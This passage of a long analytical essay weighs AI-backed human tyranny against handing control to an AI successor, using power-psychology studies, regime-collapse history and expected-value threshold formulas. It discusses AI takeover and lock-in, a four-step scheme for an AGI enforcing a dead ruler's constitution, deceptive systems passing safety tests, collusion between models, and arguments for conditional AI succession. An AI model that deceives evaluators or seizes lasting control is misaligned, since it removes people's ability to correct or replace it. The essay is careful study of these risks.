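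The commenter read Herd as assuming that the ruler has some small chance each day of asking his AI to help him become wiser. Even if the chance were only 1% a year, he would almost certainly ask within a thousand years. But he might first make a request that changed him permanently, such as asking the AI to remove his doubts. If the chance of that were 3% a year, he would ask for wisdom first only about a quarter of the time, however long he lived.

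The AI would also influence what the ruler wanted. An AI that pointed out contradictions in his beliefs might lead him towards the views Herd expects. Another could tell him, perhaps truthfully, that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism or Scientology. The commenter thought people who share Herd's outlook had shaped today's AI, so Herd's confidence about where reflection leads may come partly from the kind of AI adviser he has in mind.

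Herd answered that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, because the average person's goodwill would be enough. That makes his case simpler but removes much of what was new in it. He argued in his essay that a ruler's initial values are unlikely to determine the long-term outcome, but those values matter a great deal if ordinary goodwill has to be enough.

Another commenter noted that many physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape culture to protect his reputation. Herd thought the easiest way to be admired is to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". But people who can't think badly of their ruler can't tell him when he is wrong, and Herd was counting on critics to help the ruler improve.

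### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists often study power by asking people to remember a time when they had some, or by putting them in charge of others in an experiment. Early results suggested that power harms character. In 2016 the psychologist Dacher Keltner cited studies in which rich people gave a smaller share of their income to charity and drivers of expensive cars treated pedestrians worse. His reviewer in The Marginalian (2016) suspected that powerful people were simply busier, since being rushed makes even kind people less helpful. This explanation would support Herd, because a ruler whose AI did all the work would never have to hurry.

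Larger reviews have weakened the early evidence that wealth makes people selfish. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review of more than 1,100 results in which people of higher social class were slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. Security doesn't seem to make people selfish, though the rich people in these studies still had to live among neighbours and obey the law.

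The largest review of power itself, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people. People with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted with less restraint, and their feelings explained more of the change in behaviour than their thinking did. Tyler Sabey, who led the work, said in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that power "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". People with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment.

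Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 154 papers and found that power correlated about as strongly with good forms of bold behaviour, such as innovating and sharing knowledge (0.21), as with bad ones, such as dishonesty and aggression (0.19). Each correlation explains only about 4% of the differences between people in that behaviour. The correlation with helping and altruism was slightly negative and hard to distinguish from zero.

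Power's effect on generosity may depend on whether anyone is watching. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people who had briefly been made to feel powerful or powerless, and found no significant overall effect on generosity. However, the powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more generous when others could see their behaviour, and 0.37 less generous when nobody could, although the margin of error for the second figure just includes zero. These estimates rest on only 10 and 13 results respectively, and for five of the 13, the printed margin of error doesn't contain the result, probably because minus signs were lost.

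*Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 140 people. Half watched a film chosen to arouse a desire for power, and half watched a nature documentary. Everyone then divided money between themselves and a girl in need, either in front of the experimenter or by sealing the donation in an envelope. The power film could increase giving, but the effect depended on whether the experimenter was watching.

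Some of the effects cited as evidence that power corrupts also shrank when researchers repeated the experiments. In *When those who know do share*, participants held private information that their group needed. In the first experiment, people with little power shared 1.71 important pieces on average, while people with a lot of power shared 0.80. The effect size fell from 0.24 in that experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

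Overall, this research gives little support to the idea that power reliably makes people worse, and none to the idea that it makes them better. It fits best with the view that power amplifies the character a person already has. Herd can accept that view, since he thinks most people have more empathy than sadism, but it makes the ruler's starting character more important than his essay suggests.

### Who ends up with the power?

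Plato wanted to keep people who seek power for its own sake out of office because they would be easily corrupted. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), an academic review, uses his warning to argue that anyone studying what power does to people must separate its effects from the traits of those who seek it. Laboratory studies do this by assigning power at random. Historical rulers weren't chosen at random, so their cruelty could come from having power or from the kind of people who become rulers.

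Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If 0.5% of people are sadists and they are ten times as likely as others to end up ruling the world, about 5% of rulers would be sadists, which is in the middle of Herd's range. If they are fifty times as likely, about 20% would be. Herd also points out that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative. But trust matters more in elections and careers than in coups, and a plotter with an obedient AI workforce would need much less of it.

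There is little direct evidence about dictators. They don't take personality tests, so psychologists rely on biographies or on the judgement of people who knew them, usually after they had won power. The traits that Althaus and Baumann identify in some of history's worst rulers could therefore have helped those men to rise, or grown worse once nobody could contradict them. Studies of political documents are slightly more direct. Earlier research had already given good support for a link between the desire for power and more intense conflict, and *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026) combined 24 comparisons of texts from more and less intense conflicts. But most of the leaders in such conflicts have enemies, so the link doesn't show how they would behave without any.

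### From an hour of power to permanent rule

A student who spends an hour in charge of other students knows that the experimenter makes the rules and that the hour will end. No experiment has tested power that nobody can take away, which is Herd's concern, or power without accountability to anyone, which is cousin_it's. Even the smaller changes in power are hard to study. *Redefining power in social psychology*, a 2025 journal editorial, describes how experiments have suffered from a lack of validated measures of what it feels like to gain or lose power.

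Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful explained about eight times as much of people's bold behaviour as their actual position did. Herd's ruler must therefore feel safe as well as be safe. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed when almost nobody was in a position to overthrow him. A ruler who had seized power with secretly loyal AI would know that an AI can hide its loyalties, and might never trust his own AI.

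The results on visibility are harder to apply. The whole world would be watching a supreme ruler, which might encourage him to be generous. But powerful people are probably more generous in public partly because it earns them a good reputation, and someone who could order people to admire him wouldn't need to earn it. He might not notice the difference himself. *Power shapes power construal* reports three studies in which people made to feel powerful tended to describe power as a way of serving others, and it traces this to a sense of entitlement. A ruler's sincere belief in his own kindness is therefore weak evidence that he is kind.

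Herd's ranges look too confident given this evidence, especially the upper end of 99%. Nothing here shows that a secure ruler would become cruel, and cousin_it's historical cases involve profit as well as power. But Herd's argument requires the ruler to feel safe, want the truth and start out decent, and people who seize control of the world are not a random sample of humanity.

### Neither writer wants an overlord

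Herd and cousin_it would both rather delay superintelligent AI, or give it good values of its own, than have it obey a few people or many. They debated obedient AI because Herd thinks it is the most likely result of the current path.

Herd prefers rule by a small cooperative group to rule by one person, and ideally the group would take direction from a democratic process. If each of five people had an independent 5% chance of being a sadist, the chance of a sadistic majority would be about 0.1%. The group's advantage also depends on the AI being built so that no member could gain from turning on the others. If the five seize power together, their chances of being sadists are unlikely to be independent, because plotters choose their partners.

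## Could either failure be undone?

A cruel ruler or ruling group of five would do far less damage to the long-term future if someone eventually removed them. Past rulers of this kind were usually removed, and the rest died of old age. 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to defeat by other countries, resistance at home, and the succession problem, which arises when a dictator dies or steps down and his replacement wants something different.

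### How tyrannies have ended

Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler, Mussolini, Japan's wartime government and the Khmer Rouge. Caplan argues in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that Hitler, at least, would have stayed dictator for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted. Hitler faced little serious opposition at home until the war went badly.

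Popular resistance has a fairly weak record of ending bad regimes. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers democracies as well as dictatorships, finds that regimes most often end through coups or through changes guided by the people already in charge. Low income makes popular uprisings more likely to bring a regime down, but a country with an AI workforce probably wouldn't be poor. Even when a dictator falls, the next government may be no better. Fewer than a quarter of the dictators ousted between 1946 and 2010 were replaced by democracies.

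Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors ended the worst of the killing. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's system but killed far fewer people, freed most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who later removed him stopped discussion of Stalin's tyranny but didn't bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escaped his control. The Soviet Union collapsed six years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death and in effect returned farming to private hands. Caplan thinks both regimes could have lasted much longer if their leaders had made it a priority. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng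 killed.

Research on dictators in general seems to contradict this emphasis on death. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). The regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases, more often than when the leader left in some other way, such as a coup. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor expects the advanced age of many autocrats to bring little change, because the systems they built will probably outlive them.

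Both findings can be true. By this measure, Stalin's and Mao's regimes survived their deaths, but the regimes became much less deadly. A year is also a short time, since Gorbachev came to power 32 years after Stalin died. Most of the 79 dictators weren't totalitarian, and Caplan considers ordinary dictatorships much more durable, partly because their officials have less reason to envy life abroad. A dictator's death gives someone with different values a chance to take over, but that may not happen until several dictators have died.

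### How AI could block each way out

A ruler with much better AI than anyone else could defeat or intimidate his rivals, then monitor their research so that nobody caught up. He might not need a lasting lead if, as William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), advanced technology could make defence permanently easier than attack. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them, but a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would have few such inventions left to discover. Whoever first settled a star system might then keep it indefinitely.

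Other countries would also be less of a threat to a tyranny if they were tyrannies too. Caplan takes this idea from Orwell's *1984*, in which three oppressive states share the world. Their elites have no richer, happier country to compare their own with. Secession would be a greater danger to such a world, because each new country might become free and make the others look bad.

Inside the country, a resistance movement would face AI police and informers. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last much longer, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret doubters inside the party were a greater danger to the regime. He worries about technology that could find such people, such as brain scans, or stop them from being born, such as government control of genetic engineering. AI may offer an easier method.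 MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, and designers can choose what an AI system wants, so a dictator's subjects might sincerely support him, and he would not need to spy on them if he knew they would never rebel.

A ruler who lived indefinitely could avoid the succession problem. North Korea's founder, Kim Il-Sung, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the long-time ruler of Kazakhstan, spent millions on similar research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI scientists might make more progress. MacAskill also imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

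Alternatively, the ruler could leave an AI to carry on after him. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the detailed case that this could work, and MacAskill summarises the method. AGI here means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A regime that already dominated the world would take four steps:

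1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution, which could be very complicated, and to have the enforcement of it as its goal.
2. Let it run the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of its weights in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Start up the original from time to time, and have it check that the working copies still have the same goals after everything they have learned.

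MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Digital error correction makes stored copies of the weights extremely reliable. Suppose the weights take up ten trillion bits, the regime keeps seven copies, and each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance per year of flipping. Once a year a program compares the copies and, wherever they differ, restores the majority version. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least four copies in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the yearly chance of this for any one bit is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³. Across all ten trillion bits, that is roughly one lasting error every three billion years. The regime would also have to move the copies to new hardware as the old machines wore out.

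Even so, an AI with unchanging weights can behave in unexpected ways. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin hadn't changed since training, but its surroundings had. A guardian AI would face situations its makers never imagined, and the stored original would understand them even less than the working copies would. Over centuries the guardian's rulings might move far from what the dictator meant, or it might apply the old rules so rigidly that the regime broke down. The dictator must also solve the alignment problem before he dies, because he can't correct a mistake afterwards.

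If he succeeds, the two kinds of failure are no longer distinct, because an AI with lasting control over a dead man's empire is an AI successor, even if it does exactly what he wanted.

### How small must the yearly risk be?

If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The regime has at least an even chance of lasting that long only if its yearly risk is below about 0.07%.

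| Yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so a tyranny that fell after 1,000 years would have used up less than a thousandth of one percent of that time. It would be horrific for everyone who lived under it, but it wouldn't be a catastrophic value failure unless it also ruined what came afterwards. Caplan's 5% estimate covers any tyranny lasting at least 1,000 years, so it includes some that people could recover from.

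A regime with a constant yearly risk of falling, however low, will almost certainly fall eventually. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if that risk shrinks fast enough that the risks over all future years add up to a finite total. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how this might happen. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more.

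Suppose each of these stages carries a 10% risk of collapse. After seven stages the regime would be 1,270 years old, and its chance of surviving that long would be about 48%. If the risk had instead stayed at 10% per decade, the chance would be about one in 650,000. If the risk halved at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never collapsing.

Nobody knows how far AI would reduce a regime's yearly risk of falling, and using an average guess understates its chance of lasting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI-backed regime would have a 1% yearly risk of falling and a 10% chance that its risk would be only 0.01%. The average yearly risk is about 0.9%, which implies roughly a 0.01% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The actual chance is about 9%, nearly all of it from the second case. Someone who thinks permanent AI-backed rule is probably impossible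 could therefore still consider it a serious danger.

There are good reasons to doubt that either failure would be permanent. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might fix the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he lists the claim about AI as a weak point in his argument and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, thought that the power to redesign ourselves and create new kinds of beings would make societies less stable.

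That seems right for a world with many independent groups, because they would redesign themselves in different ways and some would become very strange. MacAskill is thinking of people who use the power to stop themselves from changing, such as a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt. Such a zealot might lock in everyone else's future if he ruled the world, but not if he were one person among millions.

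### What could reverse an AI takeover?

If humans go extinct, they can't take the world back, though other intelligent life might replace them. MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would have a better than even chance of eventually rebuilding civilisation. Even if no species on Earth did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

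The chance that Earth's other mammals would eventually evolve to build a civilisation is some consolation if a pandemic kills everyone, but not much if an AI does. As MacAskill notes, the AI would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. It would have little reason to leave those mammals alone for the millions of years they would need.

If people survived but held no power, recovery would depend mostly on the AI. The forces that brought down human tyrants would have little effect on it, because there might be no foreign power to defeat it, it wouldn't need human officials who could refuse its orders, and it wouldn't grow old. It could also copy itself exactly from the start, whereas a dictator would have to find a way to pass on his values.

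An AI ruler could still lose control. If it wanted to build a more capable successor, it would face its own alignment problem and might solve it no better than the people who built it did. Several AI successors might also come into conflict, and one might find human allies useful. People would have a much better chance of regaining control in the early stages of the gradual drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, while they still had votes, property and jobs that mattered.

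A deliberate handover could include a way to reverse it. A LessWrong reader of Davidson's Forethought essay discussed with Claude whether a more powerful version of it might act as a "guardian" branch of a world government. It would serve a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Claude replied that it would want extensive checks on its power and would try to make itself unnecessary.

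Trustworthy and untrustworthy guardians would both give that answer. A term limit works only if the ruler respects it or somebody can force the ruler out. As long as people can force the AI out, they haven't given it lasting control, so the arrangement isn't yet AI succession. Once they can't, the term limit depends on the AI choosing to respect it.

### Could a successor's values improve?

People who would prefer a human tyrant to an AI often hope that he will improve or that his successors will be better, as Deng was better than Mao. They rarely have the same hope for an AI, for three reasons.

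Three arguments suggest that a failure under human control would be easier to undo than one under AI succession. First, human societies have abolished slavery and extended the vote to women, whereas there has been no AI civilisation whose record we could judge. Second, even quite bad people usually care about someone, and reflection can extend that concern to others. An AI that wants only satisfied replies from customers may have no such concern, and thinking for longer might only help it find better ways to get those replies. Third, any agent with a definite goal has a reason to protect it. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would decide against becoming kind, because it would foresee making fewer paperclips.

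These reasons count for less when the human is an all-powerful dictator. The good record is that of whole societies rather than individuals, and it depended partly on old people dying. Max Planck thought that science usually advances because a new generation replaces the old one, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. Moral progress also depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views against critics. A dictator who never aged would face neither pressure.

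A human ruler could also protect his goals much as an AI would. MacAskill points out that people may think it reckless *not* to lock in their values, because a fascist might come to power later. If the ruler could edit his own mind, he might therefore make his present convictions permanent and believe he was acting responsibly.

An AI may also have more than a single fixed goal to build on. If its developers had partly succeeded, it might have some concern for people, and it would know centuries of human moral argument. A society of many such AIs that disagreed with one another might be more likely to improve than one immortal tyrant surrounded by admirers. It seems reasonable to expect no improvement from a successor whose only goal is a high score, but much less reasonable to assume that every tyrant would improve and no AI would.

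### Is tyranny less final than extinction?

The two commenters on Davidson's essay who argued about Hitler also disagreed about finality. One thought that even if such a ruler kept many people alive, they would have so little power that the result wouldn't be much different, ethically, from extinction. The other called the two outcomes "extremely different" because survivors would have an "ongoing possibility of change" that extinction would remove forever.

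How much the chance that a tyranny falls matters depends on how bad the tyranny is. On the earlier scale, an empty universe means a loss of 100. A permanent tyranny whose future scored 30 would mean a loss of 70, so it would still be better than extinction. A permanent tyranny of mass torment that scored −100 would mean a loss of 200. If that tyranny had a chance *r* of falling early enough to leave nearly all of the future intact, the expected loss would be 200 × (1 − *r*), ignoring the suffering before it fell. The tyranny would then be better than extinction only if *r* were above 50%.

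If the tyranny were as fragile as past ones, *r* would be close to 100% and the tyranny would be far better than extinction. If it had an 81% chance of never falling, the expected loss would be about 162. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and 80,000 Hours thinks it could be.

These figures assume that people recover once the tyranny falls. Suppose instead that each fall has a 25% chance of producing a lasting free society and otherwise produces another tyranny, and that each tyranny has a 5% chance of locking itself in permanently. The chance of eventually reaching a lasting free society is then about 83%, and the chance of permanent tyranny is about 17%. The 17% is more than three times the risk from any single tyranny, because each new tyranny is another chance for lock-in.

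The commenter who valued the possibility of change is right about every tyranny so far, but all of them depended on people who could stop cooperating. The best chance to reverse an AI-backed tyranny would probably come in its first few years, before its leaders had replaced the soldiers, officials and engineers they needed. MacAskill warns that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists, because even a short period of secure power would give a regime time to develop it.

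## When would the estimates favour AI succession?

If a tyrant could make his rule permanent after only a few years securely in power, then keeping people in charge is risky, and so is handing control to AI. Comparing the two options requires one calculation that includes the probability of each failure and the size of the resulting loss.

### Deriving the threshold

Let h be the probability that human control ends in catastrophic failure, and a the probability that AI succession does. An empty universe is worth 0 and a good human future is worth 1. A good future under AI is worth v, which may be more or less than 1. A human failure is worth −dₕ and an AI failure −dₐ. Each d is 0 if the failure leaves the universe empty, and larger if it fills the universe with suffering.

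Each choice is worth the average of its good and bad outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Human control: (1 − h) − h × dₕ
- AI succession: (1 − a) × v − a × dₐ

Succession is better when its value is larger than that of human control. Rearranging that condition gives:

a < [v − (1 − h) + h × dₕ] / (v + dₐ)

The right-hand side is the succession threshold. The table shows four worked cases in which a failed successor leaves an empty universe (dₐ = 0).

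| Chance of human failure (h) | Value of a good AI future (v) | Badness of a human failure (dₕ) | Succession threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 | None |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0 | 12.5% |

If h is 10%, v is 1 and failure in either case would leave an empty future worth nothing, a handover makes sense only if AI's chance of failure is below 10%. If human failure would instead be as bad as a good future is good, perhaps because a cruel ruler torments billions, the threshold rises to 20%.

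If a good AI future is worth only 0.8, succession is the worse choice even when the AI is certain to succeed, because human control is worth 0.9 on average. If human control instead fails 30% of the time, its average value falls to 0.7, and an AI could fail one time in eight and still match it.

AI failures can also be worse than an empty universe. If dₐ were 1, the 10% threshold would fall to 5% and the 20% threshold to 10%.

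### How good would a good AI future be?

The most important input is v, because people disagree about it far more than about h. Starting from the 10% case, a change of 0.01 in either one moves the threshold by about one percentage point. Plausible values of h range from about 1% to perhaps 30%, while guesses about v differ by a factor of hundreds.

Christiano roughly guesses that flourishing unaligned AI would recover a quarter of the lost value, which suggests a v of about 0.25. At that v, handing over to such an AI would be better in expectation only if human control had more than a 75% chance of failing.

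The estimates at the other end come from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who was visiting Forethought. He thinks people left in charge would produce an "unguided" world, which nobody had steered towards any particular moral goal. He guesses that this world would have less than a tenth of the value of one that AI had designed as a fair compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of one built on the correct view, if there is one. With h at 10%, the threshold is 91% if v is 10 and above 99% if v is 100.

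Like Barnett, he is pessimistic mainly about people's motives. He expects that voters would ignore advice from AI advisers to care much more about wild animals or digital minds.

He also argues that a future could lose nearly all its value through one wrong answer to a hard moral question. For instance, the best world under one theory of how to value populations might, under another, be worth 1% of the best or less than nothing. But an AI that settled on the wrong theory would lose just as much value. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of working out ethics and creating a future worth 10, and otherwise does about as well as people would. Its good futures are then worth 1.9 on average, and the threshold is about 53% instead of 91%.

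People might also do better than he expects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, but argues that such futures need not be unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. If enough people aimed for a very good future, a good human future might be worth much more than a tenth of the best one.

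It is easy to count human mediocrity twice. Someone who expects people to waste most of the future can call that a failure and set h at 90% and v at 1, which gives a threshold of 90%. Or they can call it a mediocre success and set h at 10% and v at 10, which gives 91%. Setting h at 90% and v at 10 counts the same waste twice and raises the threshold to 99%.

The closest published calculation is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. The threshold formula gives the same answer with h = 0 and v = 1,400/40 = 35. If superintelligence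 added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's 97% is a threshold for *building* superintelligence and does not apply to a handover of power. The extra years of life come from medicine, which an obedient AI could develop while people stayed in charge. If it did, longer lives would be part of a good human future too, so they would give no reason to set v above 1.

### How likely is a chosen successor to fail?

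Most estimates of AI catastrophe include cases where AI seizes power. A chosen successor wouldn't have seized power, so its value of *a* could be much lower, though a hasty choice could make it just as high.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions to AI only after it had passed a long list of tests. He wants strong evidence that it isn't scheming, stable preferences, skill at philosophy, and a willingness to revise its values. It should also have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. But he also wants AI that sometimes holds moral views no person holds, and examiners may find it hard to tell whether such a view is a discovery or a mistake.

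Demanding tests can also increase the proportion of deceivers among the systems that pass. Suppose 10% of candidate systems are patient deceivers that pass every test, and a strict test passes only 20% of the honest ones. Deceivers would then make up 36% of the systems that passed. A test helps only if it is harder for a deceiver to pass than for an honest system, as a direct examination of the system's internal workings might be.

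The person choosing the AI may be a bigger problem than the AIs available. Under a secure tyrant, h is close to 100%, so almost any decent AI would be an improvement. But the tyrant would choose the AI, and he would probably pick one that kept his regime going. To prevent people from using a handover to grab power, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments hand over only when models from several companies agree on the plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. That would make it harder for one company to slip its own interests into the plan. It would help much less if the companies had trained their models on similar data and the models shared a mistake, or if one ruler controlled all the companies.

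### What is waiting worth?

The threshold compares handing over now with never handing over, but people could also wait and learn more. Suppose a is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and permanent human control would fail 10% of the time. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, handing over now and keeping control forever both have an expected value of 0.90, because each has an average failure risk of 10%.

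Suppose that a delay would reveal the true value of a. People would hand over if it was 5% and keep control if it was 15%, so knowing the answer would be worth the average of 0.95 and 0.90, or 0.925. But a coup or an engineered pandemic might happen during the delay. If the delay carries a 1% risk of human failure, waiting is worth 0.916. At a 5% risk, it is worth 0.879, which is less than the 0.90 from acting at once. The break-even risk is about 2.7%.

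This assumes the risk during the delay comes on top of the 10%. If the 10% already includes it, people who end up keeping control lose nothing extra by waiting, and the break-even risk rises to about 5.3%.

Real tests would reveal much less. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 15% risk passes 85% of the time. He notes that these tests can identify a clearly terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the example above, a single test would raise the value of waiting only from 0.90 to 0.9025, and a delay with a risk above about 0.3% would cancel that gain. Repeated tests would reveal more, unless a deceptive system passed them all.

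Waiting also gives researchers time to make AI safer. Suppose a falls by a tenth of its value each year, while human control has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, or roughly 10% over a century. Waiting another year then reduces the total risk as long as a is above about 1%. If the yearly risk under human control were 1%, that threshold would be about 9%. In the first case, someone who compared only handing over now with never handing over would hand over once a fell to 10%, ten times the threshold. Waiting reduces the total risk only while AI safety keeps improving.

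According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The proposal concerns building superintelligence, not handing over control, but the same arithmetic applies. A total risk of 2.7% over 14 years is only about 0.2% a year, so a delay that long would need unusually good protection against tyranny and misuse, some of which might come from spreading power.

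Bostrom is wary of badly enforced pauses. Like Caplan, he fears that enforcement could lead towards totalitarianism, and he adds that a national security exemption could move AI work into the military and make a coup easier. In many of his scenarios, the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. Since he counts only people alive now, he gives a long delay no credit for protecting future generations.

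*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper on how companies adopt AI, draws on a general result from economics that a firm facing uncertainty should usually demand more than a positive expected return before it makes an investment it can't reverse. By the same reasoning, an AI whose risk is only just below the threshold isn't yet good enough. The paper also cites a warning that waiting preserves an option only if the firm can still act later and its losses in the meantime are limited. Neither condition would hold under a tyrant who was quietly making his rule permanent.

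Firms can also run a pilot, and the equivalent here would be to let AI make a limited set of decisions while people could still take back control. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that AI systems in charge would themselves return power to people, and recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place during a handover so that there would be someone to return it to.

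Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think waiting under human control is automatically safe, since people have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. He still recommends that an early handover include a legal way for people to take power back, though that provision would have the same weakness as a guardian AI's term limit.

### Correlated risks and a divided future

The threshold formula uses only the average values of h and a, so it doesn't matter whether the two risks rise together or move in opposite directions. These averages are enough only if the losses are fixed. If AI failures are worst in the worlds where they are most likely, as evhub argued about takeovers, multiplying the average probability by the average loss understates the expected loss.

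The correlation between h and a matters a great deal once people can learn. In the waiting example, h stayed at 10% whatever the value of a. If h always equalled a, learning the answer would be worth nothing. If h were 15% whenever a was 5%, and 5% whenever a was 15%, waiting would be worth 0.95, before subtracting the risk of the delay.

Correlation between human and AI failures also matters if the two divide the future. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people keep the solar system and a generous share of resources, while AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. Suppose each side gets half of the value and has a 10% chance of ruining its half. The expected value is 90% of the total whether or not the failures are correlated, but the chance of losing everything is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

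A risk-averse person would value that difference. If they considered half the future 70% as good as all of it, the split with independent failures would be worth about 0.94 to them, compared with 0.90 for giving everything to either side.

The split helps only if each side can defend its share. If any tyrant or misaligned AI would conquer the other side and ruin both halves, the chance of keeping anything would fall to 81%, and dividing the universe would be worse than trusting one side with all of it.

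There are other reasons for people and AI to divide control. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* explains why a deal can be better than a fight for total control when the two sides want different things. For example, if most people care mainly about Earth and an AI cares mainly about distant galaxies, both could get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a related way to prevent a seizure of power. An AI that values each extra galaxy less than the last might prefer a small guaranteed share to a risky attempt to take everything.

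Such deals work best before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares them to insuring a house against lightning, which has to be done before it strikes. Waiting can therefore make a deal harder to reach, because a side that learns it is about to dominate has much less reason to share.

Trade could also fail or cause harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that a concentration of power could prevent deals altogether. Groups might also threaten to create what their rivals most dread, and if they carried out enough of those threats, the future could be worse than no future at all.

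### Should anyone decide this way?

Nobody knows the inputs well enough to trust the output. With h at 10%, a v of 0.8 rules out a handover, while a v of 100 permits one even at a 99% risk of failure, and thoughtful people hold views at both ends of that range. The formula is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a person's view. Someone who favours a handover at a 20% risk of failure must think that human control is quite dangerous, that its failures are much worse than an empty universe, or that a good AI future would be better than a good human one.

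Extreme values also produce conclusions that most people would reject. If v were a billion, as it could be for someone who simply adds up happy lives, the formula would justify giving up a 90% chance of a comfortable human utopia for a one in a hundred million chance that AI created something better. If the possible suffering is extreme, with h at 10%, v at 1 and dₕ at 9, human control is worth nothing on average, so an AI certain to leave the universe empty would be no worse.

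Risk aversion makes these results less extreme. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. If a future ten times as large counted as only three times as good, the 91% threshold would fall to 70%. But a person's reluctance to gamble with their own life may not carry over to the whole future. Someone who thinks every happy life matters equally has no obvious reason to value the trillionth less than the first.

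Another objection is about consent, because a handover affects everyone, including people who would vote against it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and that we don't let children vote. He also expects digital minds to vastly outnumber people, in which case keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. But voters can remove their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote. His point about digital minds is stronger, but it is a better argument for sharing power with them than for people giving up theirs.

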